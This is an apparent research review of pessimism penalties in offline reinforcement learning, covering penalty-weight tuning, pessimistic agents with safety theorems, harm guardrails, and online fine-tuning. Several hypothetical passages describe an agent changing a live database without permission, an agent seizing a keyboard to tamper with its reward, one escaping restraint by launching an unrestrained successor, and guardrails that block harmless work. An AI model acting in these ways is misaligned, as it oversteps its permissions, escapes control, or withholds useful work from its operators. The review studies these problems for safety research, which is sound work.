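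A more recent sweep comes from offline meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on records of many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty on Q-values much like CQL's and tests weights (β) of 0.5, 1 and 5. In two versions of a task where a simulated cheetah must run at a target speed, performance was noticeably worse with a weight of 5 than with the two smaller weights. In a simple navigation task, all three gave similar results. Removing the penalty hurt performance in many settings but slightly improved it on a hopping task. Three weights and three training runs per setting are too few to locate the best value, but they show that the same increase in weight can hurt performance on one task and barely affect it on another.

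Yang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed the penalty weight from part of the problem. They define Q-values through inequalities that involve only recorded actions. If the outcomes of actions don't depend on chance, the exact solution never exceeds the best achievable value, and this requires no penalty weight. To turn the Q-values into a policy, however, they add a penalty on distance from the recorded actions. They tuned its weight, α, separately for each of ten simulated environments. The chosen values ranged from 0.003, for tasks such as walking a humanoid robot through a maze, to 0.3, for moving a single cube. The weight was 0.01 or less in all five navigation environments and 0.1 or more in all five manipulation environments.

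Differences in reward size may explain some of this hundredfold spread. But the tuned weight is 0.3 for the single-cube task and 0.01 for one of the mazes, even though the recorded returns in both range from 0 down to about −199. The tuned values alone do not show how much a different weight would have hurt performance.

### Evidence that the weight can be forgiving

*Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a setting that needs little tuning. The paper's method, PRDC, searches the whole dataset for the situation and action most similar to the current situation and the policy's proposed action, then pulls the policy towards the action it finds. This setting, β, controls how much the situation counts in the search. If β is very large, the match has to come from almost the same situation, so PRDC penalizes distance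 from what the recorded policy did there, as TD3+BC does. If β is very small, PRDC accepts any action in the data, even one that suits a completely different situation.

Ran and colleagues tried β values of 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 1,000 on the hopper, halfcheetah and walker datasets. On the medium-quality hopper data, 0.1 and 1,000 did badly, and values from 1 to 5 did well. The researchers found that performance stayed high over a wide range of values on all the datasets and concluded that β takes little effort to tune.

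Unlike the weights in the other sweeps, this β determines which recorded action the policy moves towards. A separate setting, which Ran and colleagues held fixed, determines how strongly the penalty pushes it there. Their result therefore provides little evidence about how sensitive an agent is to the strength of its penalty, though it suggests that a better choice of what to penalize can make a method less sensitive to its settings.

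"Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares TD3+BC with its own method, PRDC, on a line of 102 cells in which the agent must always move right to reach the goal. In the hardest dataset, the even-numbered cells contain only moves to the left, and 99% of the moves in the odd-numbered cells go left. TD3+BC failed on this dataset. PRDC learned to move right everywhere because it could copy the rare moves to the right from neighbouring cells. This works because a move to the right means the same thing in every cell. In a hospital, a treatment that helped one patient might harm another whose records look similar.

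Some ordinary penalties also have ranges where changing the weight has little effect. NEUBAY's average locomotion score, for example, barely changed under a light uncertainty penalty, though it fell under a heavy one. This is consistent with the KL example, where the probability hardly moves until β approaches the threshold. A sweep can show that the range it covers is safe, but a value just outside that range may behave very differently.

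### Why the records alone are a poor guide

In supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers, the standard way to choose such a number is to hold back part of the data, train with several settings, and keep the one that best predicts the held-back part. Here, developers can use held-back records to check the Q-network's accuracy on recorded actions, but they can't directly check its accuracy on the actions the penalty exists to control, because the records contain few or none of those.

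A designer can't reliably choose the penalty weight by comparing agents' own estimates of their return. A penalty on Q-values lowers those estimates, so picking the weight with the highest estimated return would tend to favor the weakest penalty. The agent trained with that penalty might have the highest estimates only because they are the most inflated.

Another approach is off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by other policies to estimate how well a finished policy would perform. One common method, fitted Q evaluation (FQE), trains a new Q-network to predict that policy's returns. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) point out that FQE has its own settings, which researchers usually tune with online trials. They add that FQE substantially overestimated returns in several domains in the main earlier study of its use for this purpose,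 from 2020.

The remaining option is to run the candidate policies, which can take many episodes. Suppose there are eight candidates, the return from a single episode has a standard deviation of 20, and the best two policies differ by 5 in average return. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 2.5, half the gap, takes 128 episodes for each of the two. Running all eight policies for that many episodes takes 1,024 in total.

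Testing several penalty weights is easy in a simulator. Yang and colleagues used 400 test episodes per task for each of their main scores. In a hospital, 1,024 episodes could mean 1,024 patients, and a policy with too weak a penalty would choose the treatment for some of them. The hospital could leave the weakest penalties out of the trial, but then it would not find out whether a weaker penalty works better.

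### Counting the trial runs

Researchers usually tune the penalty weight in the benchmark's own simulator. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes many published scores hard to compare. Methods that supposedly learn from fixed data have often relied on extensive, undocumented online testing, and some papers use different settings, or different ranges of settings, for each task. The score then depends partly on how much tuning the researchers did.

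Jackson and colleagues propose treating a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting, the same on every dataset. For ReBRAC, the range for the weight on imitating recorded actions runs from 0.0005 to 1. They train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the ranges and record many test episodes from each. They then use the recordings to simulate what would happen to someone who could run only a limited number of trials.

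Each simulation draws eight of the 20 policies. A bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing trials among uncertain options, chooses which policy to try in each episode, favouring those that have scored well so far or have had few trials. When the budget runs out, the policy with the highest estimated return goes into use, and its true average return is the simulation's result. Averaging 500 simulations at each budget gives a curve of performance against the number of trial episodes.

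Jackson and colleagues applied this to ten earlier algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well on every dataset. ReBRAC was best at some budget on five datasets, and IQL, which learns its values only from recorded actions, was best at some budget on four. Outside the locomotion tasks, MOPO and two other methods that learn a model of the world never ranked above sixth or beat plain imitation, however many trials they were allowed. Their inventors had tested them only on locomotion, and Jackson and colleagues suspect that the methods' settings were too closely fitted to it.

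Plain imitation has no penalty weight to tune, which is an advantage when trials are scarce. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work by Vladislav Kurenkov and Sergey Kolesnikov, who found that under restricted budgets, imitation outperformed the offline methods they compared. A method with a higher top score may therefore be the worse choice for someone who cannot run enough trials to reach it.

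Early on, more trials can make the choice of policy worse. On the medium-quality hopper data, some ReBRAC policies, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, had lower average scores than others but higher best scores. The probability of preferring a distractor rose as the bandit gave each policy its first trial.

Suppose one policy always scores 95, while each of three erratic policies scores 100 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 80. After one trial of each, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one erratic policy has scored 100 and looks best. Choosing the top scorer therefore gives an average score of about 82 in later use, which is worse than the 84 from choosing at random. An agent picks an overrated action for the same reason. With enough trials, the steady policy's higher average would become clear.

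### Tuning without any trials

Fellows and colleagues try to eliminate the trials. Like NEUBAY, their method SOReL trains an ensemble of models on the records, then a policy that does well on average across them. It uses the median return in the simulated environments to predict how the policy will do in reality, and the spread of returns to judge how reliable that prediction is.

The designers can use the forecast to choose the settings for training the policy. To choose the models' settings, they use posterior information loss, which is the expected KL divergence between the models' predictions and what really happens. Fellows and colleagues prove that this loss limits how far the policy can fall short of the best one, and they estimate it from the recorded data alone. On standard locomotion benchmarks, the average error in SOReL's forecasts was less than a quarter of FQE's. After they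 calibrated the loss, the policy's true return consistently fell within the range of simulated returns.

A companion method, TOReL, tunes other algorithms, including ReBRAC and IQL, in the same way. Its forecast only has to rank the candidates correctly, which is easier than predicting their returns. Fellows and colleagues report that TOReL, without running any trial episodes, made choices that performed as well as or better than those of the bandit that Jackson and colleagues used. This is the best evidence here that designers can sometimes set a penalty weight from the records alone.

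Still, no method of this kind can supply information that the records lack. If a novel action could be better or worse than the familiar one and the records look the same either way, any tuning method that uses only those records will produce the same weight in both cases. The agent will therefore take the worse action in one of them. An ensemble can produce a sensible guess from general assumptions about how environments behave, and such guesses seem to be good on simulated robots. In a new domain, the designers would need some reason to think that the assumptions still held.

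### What a test score leaves out

All of these methods look for the penalty weight that gives the highest measured or predicted return. That is the right goal if the designer only wants a high return. But if the designer also wants the penalty to discourage harmful actions that nobody foresaw, this goal biases the choice of weight, because harms that don't affect the return don't influence that choice.

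Suppose the rare action in the KL example is the old maintenance script that lets a software agent change a live database without permission. Using it earns 1 more than asking first, because the agent finishes more tasks. Suppose also that each use does damage worth 5, which the reward does not include. The average results per decision, compared with always asking, are then:

| β | How often the agent uses the script | Measured gain | Gain after counting the damage |
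|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.003 | −0.01 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.13 | −0.52 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.96 | −3.83 |

A tuner who chooses among these three weights by measured gain picks 0.1, the most harmful one. This can happen without anyone deciding that safety matters less or knowing that the script exists. More trials would only make the tuner more confident in the choice, and a perfectly accurate offline forecast of the measured return would lead to the same weight.

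Including the damage in the reward would solve the problem in this example, because each use of the script would then score −4. This works less well for rare accidents. If a policy causes a serious accident once in every 1,000 episodes, there is an 88% chance that none will occur in 128 test episodes. The accident may be harmful enough to make the policy a bad choice, but the tuner will usually see only the higher scores that come from taking the risk. If several such policies are tested, those that happen to avoid an accident will also look better than those that don't.

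Tuning on return can also favour caution, when unfamiliar actions lead to visible failures. A tuner would have kept the penalty that nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on the medium-quality hopper data, and Yang and colleagues settled on a fairly strong pull towards the recorded actions for the cube task. Tuning keeps only as much pessimism as helps the test score. That may be enough to prevent hidden harms too if they come from the same unfamiliar actions that lower the score, but tuning favours a weaker penalty if they come from unfamiliar actions that raise the score, as with the maintenance script.

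A designer could guard against this by setting a minimum weight before tuning and letting the tuner choose only values above it. In the database example, a minimum of 1 would limit use of the script to 0.3% and give up nearly all of the measured gain. The designer would have no test result to justify that loss, and would have to choose the minimum on some basis other than measured return.

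## Pessimistic agents built for safety, and what their guarantees cost

One way to set an agent's pessimism is to decide how much risk of an unprecedented event to accept, then calculate how pessimistic the agent must be to keep the risk below that level. Cohen and Hutter proved a theorem in 2020 that allows this calculation for an idealized agent, and Ebtekar and Cohen proved a similar one for a simpler agent in April 2026. The required pessimism is extreme, and it keeps the agents from unprecedented successes as well as unprecedented disasters.

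### Planning for the worst plausible world

The 2020 agent has a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about the observations and rewards that follow from any sequence of actions. The list can be infinite, but it has to include a model of the true world. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it gains experience.

At each step, the agent ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a share β. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any kept model predicts. It then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because it keeps more models.

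Suppose the software agent with the old maintenance script has four leading models of what will happen if it asks for permission or uses the script:

| Model | Probability | Value of asking | Value of using the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 6% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D | 3% | 0.6 | 0 |

At β = 0.95, the agent keeps A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 96%. The script's worst case is 0.7, so the agent uses the script. At β = 0.98, the agent also keeps D, which lowers the script's worst case to zero, so the agent asks instead. Once the agent keeps D, D's probability doesn't affect the decision, and the agent would still ask if that probability were 30%. As with the KL penalty, a small change in β can reverse the decision.

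Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to hand control to the mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It hands over control if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive number. For example, if values run from 0 to 1 and the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, a mentor value of 0.8 and a worst-case value of 0.5 lead to a handover 15% of the time. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent always hands over control.

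### Doing at least as well as the mentor

In the long run, with probability 1, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of a handover falls to zero. This is a weaker goal than finding the best possible policy, but Ebtekar and Cohen explain that an agent certain to find the best policy in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that do permanent damage. The 2020 result also sets no limit on how long the agent could take to catch up with its mentor.

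The agent does better than the mentor in at least some cases. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time for any β, so even a very pessimistic agent does more than imitate the mentor.

### The safety theorem and its price

In the safety theorem, an event is any condition that a program can check from the history of actions, observations and rewards, within limits on computing time and memory. The designers set these limits when they choose the list of models, but they don't have to describe the event or even think of it. For any such event, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

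(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c depends on the event.

The proof uses a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Its prior probability is c times that of the true world. Until the event happens, this doomed model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no experience can favour either of them and the ratio c never changes. If the agent keeps the doomed model, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. The agent then takes some other action with a positive worst case or, if there is none, hands over to the mentor. (Real rewards are always above zero, which ensures that handovers of this kind eventually stop.)

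It remains to show that the agent always keeps the doomed model. Misleading experience could lower the true world's probability, and the doomed model's probability would fall in proportion. But the chance that the true world's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%, so with probability at least 99%, the doomed model's probability stays above c · w/100. The models that the agent discards have a combined probability of less than 1 − β, so if 1 − β is at most c · w/100, the doomed model cannot be one of them.

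Suppose c is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, w is 0.5, and the designer accepts a 1% risk. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰ × 0.5, which is about 5 in a billion. The agent has to guard against enough of the hypotheses it considers plausible to cover about 99.9999995% of its belief.

These numbers are generous. Under a common choice of prior, a model's probability halves with each bit needed to describe it, so c = 2⁻²⁰ corresponds to an event that adds 20 bits to the description of the world, less than three characters of ordinary text. For an event that adds 30 bits, 1 − β would have to be about a thousand times smaller. A starting probability of 0.5 for the true world is also high. Cohen and Hutter suggest reaching such a level by letting the mentor take all the actions for an initial period while the agent learns. This can raise w but leaves c unchanged for any event that doesn't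 occur during that period.

The theorem may also bear on reward tampering. Suppose operators score the agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. Their satisfaction and the typed numbers have always agreed, so the agent can't tell which one determines its reward. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses would expect little reward from seizing it, because the operators would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and unsettled.

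In a post announcing the paper in February 2020, Cohen wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. More pessimism would almost certainly make the agent less likely to outperform humans, and it would need more observations before it started acting.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent maximizes its average reward over all its models, as an ordinary Bayesian agent would, instead of keeping only some of them. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models allow for rewards far below that, down to −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose, which explains the name "Golden Handcuffs".

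The agent hands over to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or less. If it assigns probability p to a reward of −L from now on, that value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so it always hands over once p reaches 2/(L + 1). That threshold is a 2% chance of disaster when L = 99, and about 2 in a million when L = 2²⁰.

The agent may have several mentors, and it also hands control to them at random so that it can learn from them. At step t, it does so with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a random handover a million steps in lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts for about 100 steps on average before the next one. A mentor is then in control about 70% of the time. The share falls to about 26% after a billion steps and eventually to zero. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule for the proof, and a practical version might need less help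 from mentors.

Unlike the 2020 result, the performance theorem gives a rate. It bounds the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are worse than its best mentor's by a fixed margin ε. The expected number of such steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), so their expected share falls to zero.

The safety theorem is also stronger than the earlier one, because it allows no probability of failure and doesn't depend on how complex the true world is. The agent will never cause an event before a mentor does if

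L ≥ 2^(K+C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can check for the event. C is a constant that depends on the programming language, and the paper gives no value for it.

The agent's models are all the programs that could generate its observations and rewards, and a program's prior probability halves with each added bit. Some of these programs behave like the real world until the event happens and then give a reward of −L forever. Adding one bit to the event's description halves the probability of these programs, so L has to double to keep the expected loss the same.

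A larger L weakens the performance guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls relative to its best mentor over T steps, and one term in that bound is 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). A shortfall can't exceed 1, so the sum can't exceed T anyway, and the bound adds no information until T is greater than 216(L + 1)⁶. With L = 9, that is 216 million steps. With L = 2²⁰, which covers events for which K + C is at most 20, it is about 3 × 10³⁸ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take roughly 10²² years, and each further bit of K + C multiplies the time by about 64.

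The agent may catch up much sooner, because the limit is only what the proof guarantees. But a designer who wants both guarantees at once has no proof that the agent will perform well within any realistic time.

### Good surprises are blocked too

Both safety theorems apply whether the event is good or bad. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent will avoid some harmless or useful actions. It also won't achieve outcomes that require superhuman performance no mentor can reach, provided L is large enough to cover them.

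Suppose an agent runs a warehouse whose human managers have never shipped more than 1,000 parcels in a day. The agent works more efficiently and has shipped 1,000 by the afternoon. If it is sufficiently pessimistic, it will not ship another that day, even though it has no evidence that doing so would cause harm. A short program can check whether a 1,001st parcel has left that day, and the agent has no evidence against a model in which everything goes wrong when one does.

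A mentor can lift the restriction by setting a precedent, for example if a manager takes over that afternoon and sends one more parcel. With a larger L, one precedent may not be enough. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for an event, then under the theorem the agent will not cause that event until it has happened at least 36 times.

A mentor can set a harmful precedent in the same way. In the coin example, an observer who suspects a slight bias towards heads will eventually become 99% sure of it, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. A program can easily check for this event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. The mentor must therefore usually cause it, when an ordinary toss comes up heads after the agent has already chosen heads many times. The agent's earlier actions can thus make a normally safe action by the mentor set off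 the event. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the related problem that each mentor inherits the results of others' actions, and say that researchers need to study whether mentors can still avoid bad events.

More capable or adventurous mentors would raise the limit on the agent's performance. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using them if formal verification can show that they are safe. Designers would then have to show that a highly capable policy is safe without relying on pessimism, which is much of the problem that the pessimistic agent was supposed to solve.

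### Mistakes that the performance results overlook

Matching a mentor in the long run is less reassuring if the agent can first make a mistake it can't undo. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, an agent can't tell which action is which. They object that guarantees like that of Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with the mentor only from the states the agent has already reached. An agent that has chosen Hell therefore counts as successful, because the mentor could do no better from there.

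The performance theorem for Golden Handcuffs also compares the two from the agent's current position, so the same objection applies. The safety theorems partly address it by showing that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not be the first to choose Hell, provided that no mentor ever chooses it and a short program can recognize that choice.

Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes all the choices from then on. Their agent asks for help when its situation is too different from every one in which the mentor has recommended the action it is considering. They assume that advice given in one situation works almost as well in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. Under this and some standard assumptions, the agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor and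 its rate of requests for help both fall to zero.

The agent needs a reliable way to measure similarity. The number of requests grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 requests in a million steps for one dimension and about 534,000 for ten. The guarantee also extends only to the mentor's level of performance.

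### Patterns that humans miss

Cohen has given several reasons to think that the performance lost to pessimism may be acceptable. One is that a careful reasoner can do better than people without doing anything unprecedented. In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter ask how often humans fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They answer, hesitantly, "very often", and expect an agent with β = 0.99 to exploit such patterns.

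But β = 0.99 is far below the level needed for safety in the worked example, where 1 − β was 5 in a billion. The argument can still hold at that level for patterns the agent sees repeatedly. If each observation doubles the odds in favour of a pattern, 28 observations take the agent from even odds to within 4 in a billion of certainty. The warehouse agent might learn that parcels break less often when heavy items go in first, and then always pack them that way, as long as the managers sometimes packed them that way too.

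Evidence of this kind can't make an unprecedented action acceptable, because the doomed model makes the same predictions as the true one about everything seen so far. The agent can therefore improve on its mentor by choosing better among actions that have already been tried, much as an offline agent can combine the good parts of different records, but it can't make discoveries that require doing something for the first time.

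Cohen and Hutter also reason that an agent with no pessimism would do much better than a human on most tasks, so one with more pessimism should still do modestly better, unless performance drops suddenly as β rises. Such a drop is quite possible. In the four-model example, the agent stops using the script somewhere between β = 0.95 and β = 0.98. If the script is harmless and worth 0.9, the agent loses a third of its reward by making this switch.

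### Pessimism about chosen questions

An agent could also be pessimistic about some things and neutral about the rest. Cohen proposes this in *Safety cases for Pessimism*, with the example of an agent trained on a world-model that an adversary has chosen. The adversary tries to make the agent's rewards low, but it must pick a model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. If lies are always punished in the training data, the adversary can choose a model in which every lie is punished, including those no human would detect. The agent can then be pessimistic about whether it is telling a lie and ignore far-fetched worries, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

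This should reduce performance much less than general pessimism does, but it protects less against dangers that nobody foresaw. An agent that is pessimistic only about lying could still use the maintenance script. A broader question, such as whether an action is harmful, would cover the script and many other cases, but the agent would need data about what counts as harm.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail, a separate check on each action an agent proposes. The guardrail considers several theories of the world that fit the data, and rejects the action if harm is too probable under any credible theory. A theory is credible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. A smaller α lets in more theories, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

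They tested this in a simulated game in which the agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action has ten features that are either present or absent, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game, so the most rewarding actions tend to be the most dangerous. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about the hidden list.

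With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. This happened even when the permitted probability of harm was fairly high, because with so many theories, the one that gave the highest probability of harm was usually an overestimate. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. Values in between gave results similar to those of a simpler guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all the theories. The theorem requires α to be below 0.01/1,024, or about 1 in 100,000, for 99% confidence that the guardrail never underestimates the danger, and this is in the range where the guardrail is extremely cautious.

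The game is a hard test because the actions that earn the most reward are also the ones that might cause harm. The experiment shows that in this situation, pessimism can reduce performance substantially even when it applies only to harm. A guardrail that assesses only harm should interfere much less where most useful actions are clearly harmless. Bengio and colleagues list limiting excessive caution as an unsolved problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

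Related designs use different tests for blocking an action. The guardrail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) can block an action if it is plausibly harmful under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. This protects against misreading an instruction, but it will reject more actions when instructions are vague. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a guardrail withholds an AI system's prediction if releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much compared with saying nothing. That comparison should reduce unnecessary caution in situations that are already dangerous, where a fixed limit on the probability of harm might block every action, including those that would help.

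### Whether excessive caution fails gracefully

Cohen's last argument in *Safety cases for Pessimism* is that if pessimism hampers an agent too much, the failure will be graceful, not catastrophic. This is often true. For example, a warehouse agent that stops at 1,000 parcels loses some business, but its managers can see why and send the rest themselves.

This is true only if stopping or handing over is safe. In the exploding game, the episode ends when the guardrail rejects every action. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation needs a surgeon nearby who can take over. The more an agent's abilities exceed its mentor's, the more likely it is to hand over a situation that the mentor doesn't know how to handle.

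If designers lower β or L until the agent becomes useful, hidden harms don't count against the weaker setting, which is also the drawback of tuning a penalty weight on test scores. Designers can use the theorems to determine when a guarantee no longer applies, but only for events whose complexity they can estimate.

### From idealized agents to working ones

No one can build either agent as described. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates theirs, but it is practical only for very simple sets of models. The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable, since it averages over every possible program, and no program can decide in every case whether its handover condition holds. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that existing machine-learning methods can approximate it, because neural networks also seem to favour simple explanations. Neither paper reports an experiment, and Ebtekar and Cohen write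 that experiments will have to show whether the agent can be safe and useful enough for real tasks.

The code repository *Pessimistic Agents* contains a small implementation of the 2020 agent, including a practical version that replaces the list of world-models with a probability distribution over each Q-value and uses a low quantile of that distribution. If the distribution is a bell curve, its 5% quantile is the estimate minus 1.64 times the uncertainty, which is the ordinary pessimism penalty with λ = 1.64. This makes the agent much easier to compute, but the safety proof doesn't carry over automatically. The proof requires the doomed model to be among those the agent considers, whereas a network's uncertainty about a Q-value may be small even for an action that would cause something unprecedented.

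Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that an agent of their design could also escape its restraint by building another agent without that restraint. A mentor who takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the new one.

The safety theorem could prevent this in some cases. If a short program can recognize the launch of an unrestrained successor, and no mentor has ever launched one, an agent with a large enough L won't either. But software agents and their mentors start other programs all the time. A program that distinguishes a dangerous successor from an ordinary tool might be very long, and L would have to double for every bit of its length. If L is too small to cover the launch, the handover rule still applies only to the original agent, and the theorem doesn't limit what the successor does.

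## Lifting the penalty during online fine-tuning

An agent that learns online tries the actions it overrates and soon corrects its estimates of them. It avoids the actions it underrates, so it never learns their true value. A pessimism penalty therefore reduces overestimates, which the agent can usually correct without it, and worsens the underestimates that persist.

In the earlier choice between a familiar and a novel action, an agent that keeps λ at 1 never tries the novel action, because taking the familiar one doesn't reduce its uncertainty about the novel one. At λ = 0 it would try the novel action immediately, and repeated trials would show that action's actual value.

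Developers therefore have good reason to remove the penalty when online fine-tuning begins. But the switch can badly degrade the policy learned offline, and researchers do not fully agree on why.

### How low estimates can erase a good policy

In offline training, the policy depends mainly on how Q-values compare with one another. CQL can push all of them far below their true values without harming the policy, provided that the best action still has the highest Q-value. During online fine-tuning, the agent receives rewards on their true scale and combines them with these low estimates.

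*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) shows how fine-tuning can initially make the policy worse. Suppose the trained policy's usual action has a true value of 10 but a Q-value of 2. While exploring, the agent tries an action with a true value of 5 and a Q-value of 1. Training raises that Q-value towards 5. If it overtakes the usual action's Q-value before that one has been corrected, the policy switches to the worse action and the agent has to relearn the better one.

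In a simulated task in which a robot picks up and places an object, agents trained with four offline methods began fine-tuning at about the same score, around half the maximum. Three improved slowly. The performance of the fourth, trained with CQL, dropped sharply and then recovered as its Q-values rose to their true range.

Cal-QL limits how low the Q-values can go. CQL's penalty pushes down the Q-values of actions that the current policy would choose. Cal-QL replaces Q(s,a) in that part of the penalty with

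max(Q(s,a), V(s))

where V(s) is the value of the policy that produced the records, which the recorded returns can supply. Once a Q-value has fallen to V(s), the penalty stops pushing. If V(s) is 6 in the example, the usual action keeps a value of about 6, and the action worth 5 can't displace it. An action worth 7 still could, because this calibration protects only against actions worse than the recorded behaviour. The change takes one line of code, and Cal-QL did better than earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

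Cal-QL kept training on the old records alongside the new experience. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning without the old records, because training on a large dataset indefinitely is slow and expensive. On a task in which a robot arm operates kitchen appliances, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to almost zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's recovered but had trouble rising above its starting level.

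Their explanation is a "downward spiral" in the Q-values. The target for each Q-value includes the Q-value of the next action, and in new situations the next action is often one whose Q-value offline training lowered. Suppose the next action is worth 10 but has a Q-value of 2. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the step before it is 1.98, so training lowers the estimate for that step even if it was accurate. If the CQL penalty is still on, it lowers the values of untried actions further. By the time the Q-values rise again, the policy may have changed too much to recover.

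Keeping the old records prevents much of this. But on the tasks tested, agents that kept both the records and the pessimism learned more slowly than agents that skipped pretraining and learned online from scratch, with the old records mixed in.

Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative, WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning), which first runs the trained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps. This gives the Q-network some real returns from the policy's own behaviour before the policy starts to change. After that, WSRL uses an ordinary online algorithm with no pessimism penalty and no old records. In their tests, it learned faster and reached better final performance than earlier methods, including those that kept the records.

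### Separating the penalty from the old data

WSRL drops both the penalty and the offline data. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) tested the two changes separately by fine-tuning CQL agents on four simulated robot tasks.

In one comparison, no agent had the old records, and only some kept the penalty. The agents without it finished as well or better on all four tasks. In the other, every agent kept the penalty, and only some kept the records. Those without the records often lost much of their success rate at the start. The main exception was a door-opening task, where the agents had little success to lose. The penalty therefore held back the final result, while the old data protected the early phase. (Even the agents without a penalty kept a little caution, because their Q-learning targets used the lower of two estimates from a group of ten networks.)

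Cho and colleagues call the early loss "catastrophic failure" and measure it as the drop from the starting success rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 online steps. The term means only that the agent completes fewer tasks for a while, not that it damages anything.

They tried many ways to prevent the collapse, including longer warmups like WSRL's, calibration like Cal-QL's, more updates per step, and different learning rates and network sizes. None worked reliably across tasks. They also added a penalty for changing the Q-network, which slowed the shift in Q-values but did not stop the collapse.

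That result fits poorly with the explanations based on low Q-values, and so does another of their measurements. They counted the situations in which the Q-network rated the new policy's action higher than the old policy's, but the Q-network at the end of training rated the old policy's action higher. This error resembles the one Nakamoto and colleagues describe, but it did not consistently become more common before a collapse. The measurement used only three runs per task. Low Q-values may still contribute, but correcting them doesn't seem to be enough.

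### An anchor that fades

ANCHOR therefore restrains the policy directly. It uses a KL penalty whose reference policy, π_off, is the policy at the end of offline training. The penalty weight falls in a straight line to zero:

βₜ = β₀ · max(1 − t/T, 0)

Here t is the number of online steps after the warmup, and T was between 40,000 and 160,000 depending on the task. ANCHOR can also keep a small CQL penalty on the Q-values throughout. In the main experiments, this penalty was a fifth of its offline strength on the two kitchen tasks and zero on the other four.

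Even when β falls at a steady rate, the constraint on the agent can loosen unevenly. With β₀ = 1 and T = 80,000, the ideal policy would choose the once-in-a-thousand action from the earlier KL example in 13% of decisions at step 64,000 and 96% at step 72,000. A real network learns more gradually, and its Q-values change during training, but most of the loosening for rare actions can still come near the end of the schedule.

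The average results over six tasks, all without the old records, were:

| Method | Restraint during fine-tuning | Success at the start | Largest early drop (points) | Success after 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | KL anchor that fades; small CQL penalty on two tasks | 45.7% | 11.7 | 95.7% |
| WSRL | No pessimism penalty | 45.0% | 36.7 | 84.2% |
| Cal-QL | Calibrated CQL penalty | 44.3% | 34.5 | 69.2% |
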